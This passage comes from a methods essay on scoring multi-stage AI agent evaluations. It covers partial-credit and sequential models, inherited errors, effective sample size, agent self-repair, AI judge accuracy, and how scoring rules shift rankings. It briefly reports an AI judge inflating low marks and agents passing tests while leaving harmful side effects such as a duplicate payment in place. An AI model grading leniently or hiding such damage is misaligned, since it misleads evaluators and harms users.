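In 1982, Masters extended this model to items that earn partial marks. His *partial credit model* compares neighbouring scores. Among people of the same ability who scored either *j* − 1 or *j* on an item, the chance of having the higher score is *F*(*θ* − *δⱼ*). Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) report in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that Masters justified the model by imagining a person who works through a problem's steps in order and earns one mark for each step completed. Even so, *δⱼ* is not necessarily the difficulty of step *j*.

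Verhelst and Verstralen show why that is wrong. They imagine two versions of a problem for 15-year-olds, both starting with the same addition and then the same division. The third step is to take the square root of the result in one version, and an integral that hardly any 15-year-old could solve in the other. Students of one particular ability might score as follows.

| | Square root | Integral |
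|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Score 1 | 45% | 45% |
| Score 2 | 15% | 45% |
| Score 3 | 30% | almost 0% |
| Passed step 2, among those who reached it | 50% | 50% |
| Scored 2, among those who scored 1 or 2 | 25% | 50% |

In both versions, half of the students who reach the division get it right. But the partial credit model uses the last row, and students who pass an easy third step leave the group that scored 2. The model therefore treats the second mark as harder to earn when the third step is easy. An evaluator who fitted this model to an agent's checkpoints and read the results as stage difficulties could blame the wrong stage.

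Tutz (1990), in *Sequential Item Response Models with an Ordered Response*, proposed a model that does describe steps. The *sequential model* uses the chance of passing a step among people who reached it, which is the second-last row of the table. If *pⱼ* = *F*(*θ* − *δⱼ*) is the chance of passing step *j*, a person gets exactly *k* of *m* steps right, where *k* is less than *m*, with probability

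$$
P(X=k)=(1-p_{k+1})\prod_{j=1}^{k}p_j
$$

The chance of full marks is the product of all *m* step probabilities. If every step is equally difficult, this equals *p* to the power *m*, the all-or-nothing formula from the ten-stage example. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) likewise derives the sequential model from items that people solve in several steps, trying each step only after passing the ones before.

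A third type, which *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) calls cumulative, uses the chance of scoring at least a given number of marks among all people, not just those who reached a certain point. All-or-nothing scoring corresponds to setting that number at full marks.

The sequential model gives each test taker a separate ability, so it corrects for one kind of survivor bias, in which the people who reach step 3 are abler than average. AI evaluations usually have few test takers and many instances, so the differences that matter most are between instances. An evaluator would have to give each instance its own difficulty at each stage, because a single "stage 2" difficulty for easy and hard instances would bring the bias back.

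### Missing results and zeros

These models also differ in how they treat steps that come after a failure. *Beyond Partial Credit* (Linacre, 1991) compares the partial credit model with a version of the sequential model by Glas and Verhelst. Suppose someone passes the first of three steps and fails the second. The partial credit model counts three steps tried and one passed, while the Glas-Verhelst model counts two tried and one passed, and treats the third as missing. Linacre compares the Glas-Verhelst approach to a high-jump competition, where nobody records a failure at a height an athlete never attempted.

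Prerequisite gates can reward an agent for failing early when blocked checks are dropped from the denominator. Treating later steps as missing avoids this problem because the model estimates ability instead of calculating a percentage. Failing the first step is evidence of low ability, while passing it and failing the second is evidence of somewhat higher ability, so the agent that gets further receives the higher estimate however many steps neither agent tried.

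A designer can also add a harder final step without changing the estimated difficulties of the earlier ones, whereas adding a level under the partial credit model changes all the estimates. In a later note, however, Linacre preferred to analyse such data with a standard rating-scale model, because in practice too many outside factors interfere with the pure step-by-step version. An agent that repairs earlier work, or skips a stage and still gets a valid result, would interfere in this way.

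### Linked stages contain less information

The ordinary Rasch model assumes *local independence*, meaning that a person's answers to different items are independent given the person's ability and the items' difficulty. Stages that use earlier stages' results usually violate this assumption, because one early mistake can cause several wrong answers.

*The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability in the Rasch Model* (Sideridis, 2011) cites Yen's 1993 work on exams for the finding that ignoring dependence between items makes standard errors too small, so the results look more precise than they are. It also gives a small example in which 94 university students solved five tangram puzzles. When the analysis allowed for a link between the last two puzzles, the estimated difficulty of the last one fell.

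Reading tests have a similar problem when several questions refer to the same passage. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) examined two tests, each with four groups of questions. The usual calculation, which treats every question as separate, substantially overestimated the tests' reliability, meaning how consistently they would measure the same people.

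An evaluator can estimate the size of the error with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would give the same precision. For *N* independent runs with *m* stages each,

$$
N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}
$$

where *ρ* is the average correlation between the results of two stages in the same run. If *ρ* is 0, every stage counts as a separate result. If *ρ* is 1, the stages always pass or fail together, so a run provides only one result however many stages it has.

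In the ten-stage example with *p* = 0.9, 100 runs produce 1,000 stage results. Under a gate or an answer key, *ρ* is about 0.54 because every stage after the first failure is also marked wrong, so the effective sample size is about 170. Treating the 1,000 results as independent would give a score of 59% with a 95% interval from 56% to 62%, but the correct interval is 51% to 66%. An evaluator who used the narrower interval could take a five-point difference between two agents as a clear result when it might easily be chance.

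Follow-through credit removes the correlation caused by inherited errors. If *q* equals *p* and all instances are equally hard, the 1,000 stage results have an effective sample size of 1,000. But stages in the same run can also be correlated because some instances are harder than others. With the mixture of easy and hard instances described above, *ρ* is about 0.25 even under follow-through credit, and the effective sample size falls to about 304.

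The simplest solution is to treat each run as one result, with a score from 0 to *m*, and to calculate the standard error from how much those scores vary between runs. Verhelst and Verstralen support this by proving that the partial credit model can describe the total score on a group of linked items without specifying how the items depend on each other. The partial credit model is therefore well suited to total scores, even though the step difficulties it gives are misleading. Separate stage results are still useful for finding where runs fail, as long as they aren't counted as extra evidence about the overall score.

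This solution works only if the groups are independent, and separate runs may not be. If an agent attempts each of ten instances ten times, the 100 runs are weak evidence of how it would do on new instances, and the evaluator should group all the runs on an instance together. Shu and colleagues' 174 missions took place in 20 simulated scenes, and a badly placed exit could stop several missions in the same scene, so the effective number of missions may be well below 174.

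## How far early errors spoil later stages

In the chain model, the gap between scores with follow-through credit and scores with a gate grows with *q*, the chance that an agent does a stage correctly when its input is wrong. The chain model assumes that agents never repair their errors. If they often do, a strict gate can fail runs that were about to succeed. In experiments, AI models have continued soundly after an error, done worse, or repaired it, depending on the model and the kind of error.

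### Failures that came from upstream

In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) counted how many failed steps trace back to an earlier failure. They used 450 cases from three company workflows (customer service, data analysis and document processing). The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both now old models, and took about four to six steps per case. A program arranged each run's steps in a dependency graph, and GPT-4o scored each step on a scale of 1 to 5.

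A step failed if it scored below a threshold, usually 3. The program labelled the failure inherited if any step it directly depended on had also failed, and local otherwise. Of 847 failed steps, 312 were local and 535 (63%) were inherited. If these labels are correct, a marker who deducts for every failed step would deduct for each original mistake almost three times on average.

The program doesn't check whether the earlier failure caused the later one. If an agent picks the wrong tool and then, for unrelated reasons, invents a figure in its summary, the program could label the first failure local and the second inherited. It can also make the opposite mistake, because a faulty step that scores just above the threshold makes the failures after it look local. On cases that experts had also marked, the program identified the right root cause 72% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 81%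 of the time.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the supposed root cause with a correct output in 30 failed runs, which confirmed the program's choice in 26. This is fairly good evidence that the early failures mattered, though part of the improvement may come from the judge's reaction to better context. Attribution probably gets worse in longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

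The 63% also can't be converted into *q*, because it is only a share of failures and the conversion would require the number of steps that passed after a failed one. GPT-4o marked most steps relative to the input they received, so a step that handled a wrong input well could pass and be left out of the count of failures. The 535 inherited failures are therefore weak evidence that answer keys reject a lot of sound work.

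Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *LongDS-Bench*. They gave five recent models long data-analysis sessions, averaging 33 requests each, in which later requests use earlier results. An AI judge compared every answer with a reference, and a coding agent then sorted the wrong answers by cause. In a "cascade error", the current work is right and the answer fails only because an earlier result was wrong, which is the case follow-through credit is meant to handle.

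Cascade errors were the largest of three categories that together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's, so they account for at least a sixth of all the wrong answers, and possibly far more. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Inherited errors can't explain the whole drop, because some of the hardest requests, such as going back to an earlier version of the analysis, can't come at the start.

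Xu and colleagues also tried clearing the agent's stored variables once during a session, which forced it to rebuild them from the conversation. This slightly helped sessions that had been going badly and hurt those that had been going well. They suggest that the reset removed corrupted results from the bad sessions. However, they sorted the sessions by accuracy on the same turns they used for the comparison. Some of the worst sessions had probably scored low by chance and would have improved on a second attempt even without the reset, so its benefit is uncertain.

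### Models that copy their own mistakes

An early error can also make a model worse at work it would otherwise do well. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. Almost every model was nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

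The runs were scored in two ways. Task accuracy requires every total so far to be right, so it is all-or-nothing. Turn accuracy measures only whether each new total follows from the previous one, even if that one was wrong, so it is follow-through marking. If errors only carried forward, turn accuracy would stay level, but it fell as the runs got longer.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history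 contained errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. On this task, *q* is close to *p* for thinking models and lower than *p* for non-thinking models. A non-thinking model's follow-through score therefore depends on both its skill and how much its own errors affect its later answers, so two equally skilled models could get different scores because one made an earlier mistake.

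Asking models to check their previous total each turn helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up their context and they failed sooner. Showing models only their most recent turns worked better, although that suits only tasks that don't need older information.

It is less clear how much this matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled this effect. These estimates are rough and come only from failed runs, and an agent can repeat itself for other reasons.

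A follow-up found that a model continued much more soundly after an error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long list of records with thinking off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. About 100 steps in, Serval changed one count in the model's own history to make it ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. Under an answer key, the later counts in the runs without reminders would be wrong, even though the model was still adding one each time.

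In another of Serval's tests, irrelevant text before each record caused wrong counts in every run. On one of the two machines used, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count, but the model made an error in the code or the sum in only 0.6% of the steps that required them. A gate that stops at the first failure would have discarded thousands of correct sums, so this result favours a gate that follows dependencies. Serval's original scoring program had a similar flaw. It gave each line a single error label, so a wrong count could hide whether the rest was right. Serval replaced the program after an outside review.

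Both studies changed only the text of a conversation, but an agent's mistake usually also exists outside the conversation, such as in a file or a customer's account. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this objection, and its title states its main finding. An agent that can't see its mistake in the record presumably has less reason to fix it. Evaluators should therefore be careful about testing a later stage with a cleaned-up history unless they also correct the files.

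### Multiplying stages tested separately

Evaluators sometimes avoid inherited errors by testing each stage separately and multiplying the success rates. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing whether agents use more authority than a job needs. In the first stage, the agent chooses from 20 "skills", which are written instructions for a type of job, and should choose the least powerful one that will do. In the second, it receives the correct skill and should choose the smallest set of low-privilege tools that the skill allows. The stages use different requests, 600 for the first and 1,543 for the second.

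Claude Opus 4.7 chose exactly the right skill 54.8% of the time and exactly the right tools 26.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated end-to-end success rate of 14.3%, the highest of ten models. GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 6.4% (42.2% × 15.2%).

The true success rate can be higher than this product, which Li and colleagues call an "optimistic upper bound" because it assumes independence and ignores the effects of choosing the wrong skill. The product already counts every wrong skill as a complete failure, so those effects can't lower it any further. And if success at one stage makes success at the other more likely, the true rate is higher than the product.

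Suppose that half of all requests are clear and half are ambiguous. An agent passes the first stage on 90% of the clear requests and 20% of the ambiguous ones, and the second stage on 45% and 7%. Its average rates are 55% and 26%, close to those of Opus 4.7, and they multiply to 14.3%. But its true success rate is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90\times0.45)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.20\times0.07)\approx 0.21
$$

This is survivor bias again, since most of the requests that reach the second stage are the clear ones. Difficulty does vary this much in *FORTIS*, where Opus 4.7 failed 3.3% of the plainly worded requests in the first stage and 77.3% of those whose wording implied a broader job. Because each stage has a separate set of requests, we can't tell whether requests that are hard at the first stage are also hard at the second. Even if agents did the second stage as well in a full run as they did separately,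 the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0% to 26.1%, given the two average rates.

The product of the stage success rates also understates overall success if agents can recover from a wrong choice or finish by another route. It overstates success if a full run makes the later stages harder, as may have happened to the agent in the navigation missions. Both effects can occur together, so an evaluator who wants an all-or-nothing score needs at least some complete runs.

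### How often agents repair their errors

The strongest evidence that agents can repair their own errors comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop software and websites. Two language models marked where errors began and ended, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without help. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. On a shared set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%.

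Agents repair far fewer errors of other kinds. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, tool use and personal apps. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had other models continue from there. Each mistake had changed something, such as a setting on the wrong phone line, and left something to repair. In a third study, *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents had to recover from badly formed commands caused by hardware faults.

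| Errors | Share repaired without help |
|---|---|
| Desktop tasks, three models | 54.8% of 1,202 |
| Web tasks, GPT-5 | 32.8% of 201 |
| Badly formed commands | 3.3–25.9% |
| Lasting mistakes, GPT-6.1-sol | 21% of 75 |
| Lasting mistakes, all 12 models | 2% of 1,437 |

The third row counts runs that still completed the task. The last two rows count corrected mistakes, whether or not the agent finished.

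The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in feedback. An agent that types into the wrong box can often see the result on its screen, but an agent that changes the wrong phone line gets a message saying that the change worked. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably correct their reasoning when they have only their own judgment to rely on. Some of the mistakes in *SecondChance* were also impossible to fix, and nobody knows whether many of the others could be fixed.

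Telling the models that they had made a mistake, or even where it was, barely raised the share they corrected, so noticing the error wasn't the only difficulty. Giving them a repair plan raised that share to 11%, and to 43% for GPT-6.1-sol. But many corrected runs still failed. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the customer-service mistakes but completed none of those tasks.

These repair rates strongly affect the chance of finishing. An agent with a 90% success rate at each of ten stages finishes 35% of tasks if it repairs none of its errors. If it repairs half of them before the next stage uses the result, its effective success rate per stage rises to 95%, and it finishes 60% of tasks. If it repairs only 2%, it finishes 36%. The formula without repair is therefore a good approximation when errors are silent, but its estimate is far too low when the agent can see them.

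Repairing only some of a run's errors may help little. Among the desktop and web runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. These figures give all-or-nothing scoring only tentative support, because a run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, so those tasks may have been harder. The results are also a reason not to gate on every error, since agents that repaired none still completed 20.6% of their tasks.

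### When to check a stage

Suppose the agent in the accounts task first reports revenue of 500,000, then notices the refunds, changes the total to 480,000 and calculates the tax correctly. If its first attempt is graded, the agent fails the revenue stage and a dependent gate blocks credit for the tax, so it scores 2/4. Grading the final files gives 4/4. The final check is fairer for work that an agent can revise before anyone relies on it, because the user still receives correct accounts.

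An evaluator who stops the run at the first bad output can't see whether the agent would have fixed it. In the study of hardware faults, agents never recovered from output with no valid command because the benchmark ended the run there. AgentEval handles retries better by scoring the latest attempt, so its 847 failures exclude many that the agents fixed by retrying.

A final check can miss damage outside the result it covers. In the personal-app tasks in *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests had left the original mistake, such as a duplicate payment, in place. The evaluator has to check for such side effects separately. The check should also come at the very end, because about 15% of the tool-use runs that corrected a mistake with the help of a plan later undid the correction.

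Some actions need a check at the first attempt because they can't be undone. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of their 129 mistakes were impossible to undo with the available tools, and no model fixed any of them. If an agent emails confidential accounts to the wrong person, sending them to the right person afterwards doesn't repair the error. A gate on the first attempt suits that stage, even if every other stage gets credit for its final version.

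## Whether human markers and AI judges can apply the rules

Follow-through credit takes more work to apply than the other rules. The marker has to find the first error, work out what each later stage should give if it starts from the wrong value, and decide whether the remaining work is still about as hard as intended. A marker who checks only a final figure only has to compare two numbers. A gate adds little work, because once the designer has decided which stages depend on which, a program can check whether the earlier stage passed.

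Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, asked twelve examiners to think aloud while marking maths and business exams for 16-year-olds. For short answers, the examiners often just compared the candidate's answer with the mark scheme. Follow-through credit depends on the slower marking they sometimes had to do when an answer was wrong or unexpected, rereading the working several times to find the problem and reconstruct what the candidate was trying to do.

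### Marker agreement in exams

Bramley (2008), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared examiners' marks with those of the team leaders who checked them, across 1,012 questions and part-questions from 38 exam papers. Where the mark scheme gave the only acceptable answer, examiner and team leader agreed exactly on 99.4% of one-mark questions and 97.0% of four-mark questions. Where the marker had to identify points that deserved credit in a freer answer, they agreed on 96.7% and 89.7% respectively. Agreement was also lower when the scheme listed more acceptable points than there were marks.

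These figures do not show the effect of follow-through alone, because Bramley put "error carried forward" in the same category as notes such as "also accept" and "only if", and an "only if" note can work as a gate. Such notes were associated with slightly higher agreement on the freer questions and lower agreement on the others. Including them did not improve predictions of agreement once Bramley had accounted for the number of marks, the type of question and the number of acceptable points. According to Curcin (2010), in *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*, the team leaders could also see the first examiner's marks, which may have raised agreement.

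Suto and Nadas, in *The ‘Marking Expertise’ projects*, come closer to testing follow-through. They looked for features of maths and physics questions that went with less accurate marking. They found four in maths, including follow-through, and seven in physics, which did not include it. Bramley reports that examiners marked the maths questions with follow-through less accurately. Suto and Nadas couldn't separate the effects of the features. They also defined follow-through marks as "contingent on the award of other marks", which describes a gate too, so their result may be about linked marks in general. Follow-through plausibly makes marking less consistent, but this research doesn't establish by how much.

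### AI judges on students' work

*RealMath-Eval* gave four AI judges a mark scheme and 224 student answers to 14 high-school maths problems, then compared their scores with those of human experts. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two humans gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two marks or more. The judges agreed with the experts much less closely, although all four did better on a matching set of 224 AI-written solutions.

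| Judge | Students: same score | Students: off by 2 or more | AI-written: same score | AI-written: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

Matching a total exactly is hard. A judge that agreed with the expert on 93% of individual marks would match the total on a 14-mark question only about 36% of the time, if its mistakes were independent and never cancelled out. But the human markers faced the same test, so its difficulty does not explain the gap between them and the judges.

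Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by at least two marks on 64 student answers. In 26 of these, the disagreement was about how severely to treat an error, and Gemini often gave follow-through credit that the expert did not. In another 20 it was about gaps in the logic, and in the remaining 18 it was about skipped steps or presentation.

In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. The expert gave the answer 2 marks out of 14 and Gemini gave it 11. Gemini identified the error and labelled it major, but gave full credit for two later results and "error carried forward" credit for others, on the grounds that the remaining work was still logical and complex enough.

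However, the mark scheme did not include follow-through credit. It was cumulative, so "3 points" beside a line meant that everything up to that line was correct. This worked much like a gate that stops scoring at the first failure. The prompt included this rule and an instruction to give the highest cumulative score the student had reached. Gemini's score of 11 is therefore better evidence that it did not apply a gate than that it can't apply follow-through. An exam board that allows follow-through might well have given this student more than 2 points.

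### AI judges on AI-written work

The results on AI-written solutions matter more for AI evaluations, where the judge is marking another model's work. *RealMath-Eval* suggests that these solutions are easier for judges to mark than students' solutions because AI errors are more predictable. The AI errors fell into tighter groups than the students' errors, and a language model gave higher probabilities to the steps in the AI errors.

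Even so, Gemini was off by at least two marks on about one in eight AI-written solutions. Those solutions came mostly from small models, such as Qwen3-8B, that had been told to write as students. They were also much shorter than a typical agent's log, so long agent runs could be harder to judge, though newer judges may do better than these four.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* had AI judges mark solutions written by GPT-4o. Gemini 3.0 Pro's marks differed from a human's by an average of 7.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 ranked the solutions about as well as Gemini did but was reluctant to give low marks. The best-fit line for its marks predicts 31% for a solution the human gave 0%, and almost 100% for one the human gave full marks. Solutions that the human marked at 20% and 80% would therefore be about 41 points apart under GPT-5.1 instead of 60. An evaluator using such a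 judge would underestimate the difference between a weak agent and a strong one.

### The wrong plate separation

The same physics study tested judges on handwritten solutions, some perfect and some with deliberate mistakes. Most judges made almost no marking errors on the perfect solutions but much larger ones on the flawed solutions. One flawed solution used 0.16 metres for the distance between two charged plates instead of the 0.15 given in the question. This changed the electric field strength and the acceleration calculated from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the mistake as a minor numerical error and gave 4/5 with error carried forward. The human marker gave 1/5 because the wrong distance invalidated both later results.

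Gemini may not have been wrong. The International Baccalaureate's rule of deducting one mark for a misread number would also give 4/5, and the study acknowledges that other human markers might have used different criteria.

*A study of hard-to-mark responses*, by Morin, Black and colleagues, distinguishes mistakes, such as misreading an answer or misapplying the mark scheme, from legitimate disagreements, which can arise because the answer is ambiguous or because the mark scheme is too imprecise to settle the matter. The plate separation case looks like a disagreement caused by an imprecise scheme, if the scheme had no rule for misread numbers. The trigonometry case looks more like a mistake, because the scheme said where credit stopped.

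The judges did agree on a relativity question in the physics study, where they had no later work to interpret. The student left out a required step and wrote nothing after it, and every judge gave 7/13 with the same marks for each part.

### Recalculating from the wrong value

A program can take over part of the marker's job. Instead of storing 96,000 as the correct tax in the accounts task, the evaluator stores the instruction "20% of the agent's revenue figure", which gives 100,000 for this run. More generally, the program gives credit for stage *k* if

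$$
\left|y_k-f_k(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\right|\le\varepsilon_k
$$

Here the *y* terms are the agent's own results, *f* is the correct calculation for the stage, and *ε* allows for rounding. Inspera's exam software carries errors forward this way, and Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether each running total followed from the previous one. Marking against an answer key uses the same test but puts the correct earlier results into *f*.

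This makes the marking consistent, as long as the evaluator can write down *f* for every stage. The program also needs the value the agent used. If an agent reports revenue of 500,000, then notices the refunds and calculates the tax on 480,000 without updating its report, the program will reject the correct tax of 96,000. The evaluator can fix this by accepting tax calculated on either revenue figure, though this slightly raises the chance of a lucky match.

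To catch errors that made the remaining work easier, the evaluator can list warning signs in advance, such as a refund total of zero, and have a person review any run that shows one. A mistake in *f* is more serious than a marker's slip because it affects every run, as a wrong answer in an answer key would.

### Clearer rubrics and simpler questions

When a program can't do the marking, the rubric can state where follow-through stops. For the plate separation, the rule could be "deduct one mark for a misread distance, then mark later results using the candidate's value". This should reduce disagreements caused by an imprecise scheme, but there is little direct evidence on how well AI judges follow such rules.

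*RealMath-Eval* tried several more general remedies on Gemini 3 Pro, and none helped much. One prompt told the model to find the first error and check whether the later steps were consistent, which is close to what follow-through requires. With that prompt, the share of student answers it mismarked by two or more marks rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Having several judges vote gave 31.2%, which suggests that many of the errors were not random slips that voting could remove. Showing the judge two marked answers to the same problem gave 26.0%, a small improvement at best.

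A rubric doesn't always make a judge more accurate either. When older judges in the physics study worked without the mark scheme, the average error of o3-mini-high rose from 11.3 to 13.9 percentage points, but o1's fell from 19.1 to 17.5. Stating a rule can also make a judge too strict, as it did when Im gave a judge the policy document.

Another option is to replace a mark out of five with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the reported tax 20% of the reported revenue?" Judging by Bramley's figures, this could help. Assuming marks are independent, two markers who agree on each mark 99.4% of the time will agree on all ten marks about 94% of the time, compared with about 71% if they agree on each mark 96.7% of the time.

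Markers can make mistakes on even simple questions if they only look for a keyword. In Morin and colleagues' study, a biology student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", but it is the blood vessels that constrict. The answer contained the right word but should not have earned the mark. Lapses of attention contributed to disagreement on 23 of the 64 hard-to-mark biology answers in the study, and most of these lapses involved keyword spotting. Some yes-or-no questions also require judgment, such as "Was the remaining work still as hard?"

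Whichever method evaluators choose, they should test it on runs that contain a carried error and report those results separately, because a sample of mostly perfect runs would make almost any judge look reliable. It also helps to have several experts mark the sample and discuss their differences. Suto, Bramley and Black (2010), in *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses*, studied meetings at which senior examiners set the correct marks for 2,025 exam answers. In all five subjects, longer discussions and sharper disagreements strongly predicted how well other markers would later agree with those marks. The runs that experts argue about are therefore a good guide to where a rubric needs another rule.

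### What a marking mistake costs

The same mistake by a judge can take away one mark or the whole score, depending on the rule. The table shows two runs of a ten-stage task in which each stage uses the result of the one before. The first run is perfect, but the judge wrongly fails stage 3. In the second, the agent gets stage 3 wrong and continues correctly from its wrong result, but the judge passes stage 3. The judge marks every other stage correctly, comparing the result with a reference answer under every rule except follow-through.

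| Rule | Perfect run: deserved → given | Run with an error: deserved → given |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-through credit | 10/10 → 9/10 | 9/10 → 10/10 |
| Answer-key partial credit | 10/10 → 9/10 | 2/10 → 3/10 |
| Gate that stops at the first failure | 10/10 → 2/10 | 2/10 → 3/10 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The gate and all-or-nothing scoring are very sensitive to a judge that wrongly fails good work. If a judge fails 5% of correct stages at random, a perfect ten-stage run scores 0.95 on average under follow-through or an answer key, and 0.76 under the gate. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it passes only 60% of the time.

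Prerequisite gating and all-or-nothing scoring are less affected when a judge misses an error, because the wrong result at stage 4 gives the judge another chance to notice it. This doesn't help if the judge has no reference answers and only checks whether each step follows from the last. In the second run, every later step would look sound to such a judge, so gating would give 10/10 instead of 2/10 and all-or-nothing scoring would give a pass.

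Under follow-through credit, a marking error at one stage usually changes the score by one mark. The decision about where credit stops can affect every later mark, and in the trigonometry case it accounted for most of a nine-mark difference. An evaluator who can have people check only a few of a judge's decisions should therefore start with that one.

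## Which model comes out ahead under each rule

Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of the same models. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, attempt a task with four stages, each using the result of the one before. X is weak at the first stage, Y is weak at the last, and Z is equally good at all four. Assume each model does a stage equally well whether the input to that stage is right or wrong.

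| Model | Success rate at each stage | All-or-nothing | Gate that stops at the first failure | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

X and Y tie under all-or-nothing scoring and follow-through credit, because neither a product nor an average depends on the order of the stages. Y scores far higher than X under prerequisite gating, because half of X's runs fail before earning any credit. Z beats X only under gating, and only for some weights. If the first three stages have equal weights, X overtakes Z when the last stage carries more than about 72% of the total weight.

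All-or-nothing scoring and follow-through credit can rank models differently too. A model with rates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 has a higher follow-through score than Z (0.79 against 0.75) but finishes fewer tasks (26% against 32%). All-or-nothing scoring favours models with similar rates across stages, because for a given average, the chance of finishing is highest when all the rates are equal.

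### SciCode under two rules

SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, scores the same runs in two ways: by the share of subproblems whose code passes its tests, and by the share of main problems in which every subproblem passes. In the first results from Tian and colleagues, the stricter score hardly separated the models. Six of the ten solved one of the 65 main problems, although their subproblem scores ranged from 17% to 25%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26% of subproblems and solved three main problems.

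In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked all 65 problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause a test to reject correct work. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the other 64, which contain 287 scored subproblems. They then ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions of those 64.

| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems solved, original | Main problems solved, corrected |
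|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 15 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 13 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 11 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 12 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 15 | 52 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 17 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 16 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 11 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 15 | 49 |
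| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 14 | 49 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 10 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 6 | 44 |

On the original version, Kimi K3 led on subproblems, while Seed 2.1 Pro led on main problems despite ranking eighth on subproblems. Seed failed 138 subproblems and Kimi failed 114, but Seed's failures were concentrated in 47 main problems and Kimi's were spread over 50, so Seed solved three more main problems.

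### How faulty tests change a ranking

A test can reject correct code for several reasons. In one matrix problem, either sign was valid for the last column, but the test accepted only one and the prompt didn't specify which. In another problem, the reference answer contained a sign error. Some tests required closer agreement than ordinary computer arithmetic can guarantee, and others required code to draw random numbers in a particular order. Hu and colleagues judged that 150 of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to recognise, which helps explain why they lasted so long.

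The 192 defects affected 155 of the 287 subproblems (54%) but 58 of the 64 main problems (91%), because a main problem has four or five subproblems on average and one bad test is enough to fail it. Averaging over more runs reduces an AI judge's random errors, but not the errors from a faulty test, which is present in every run.

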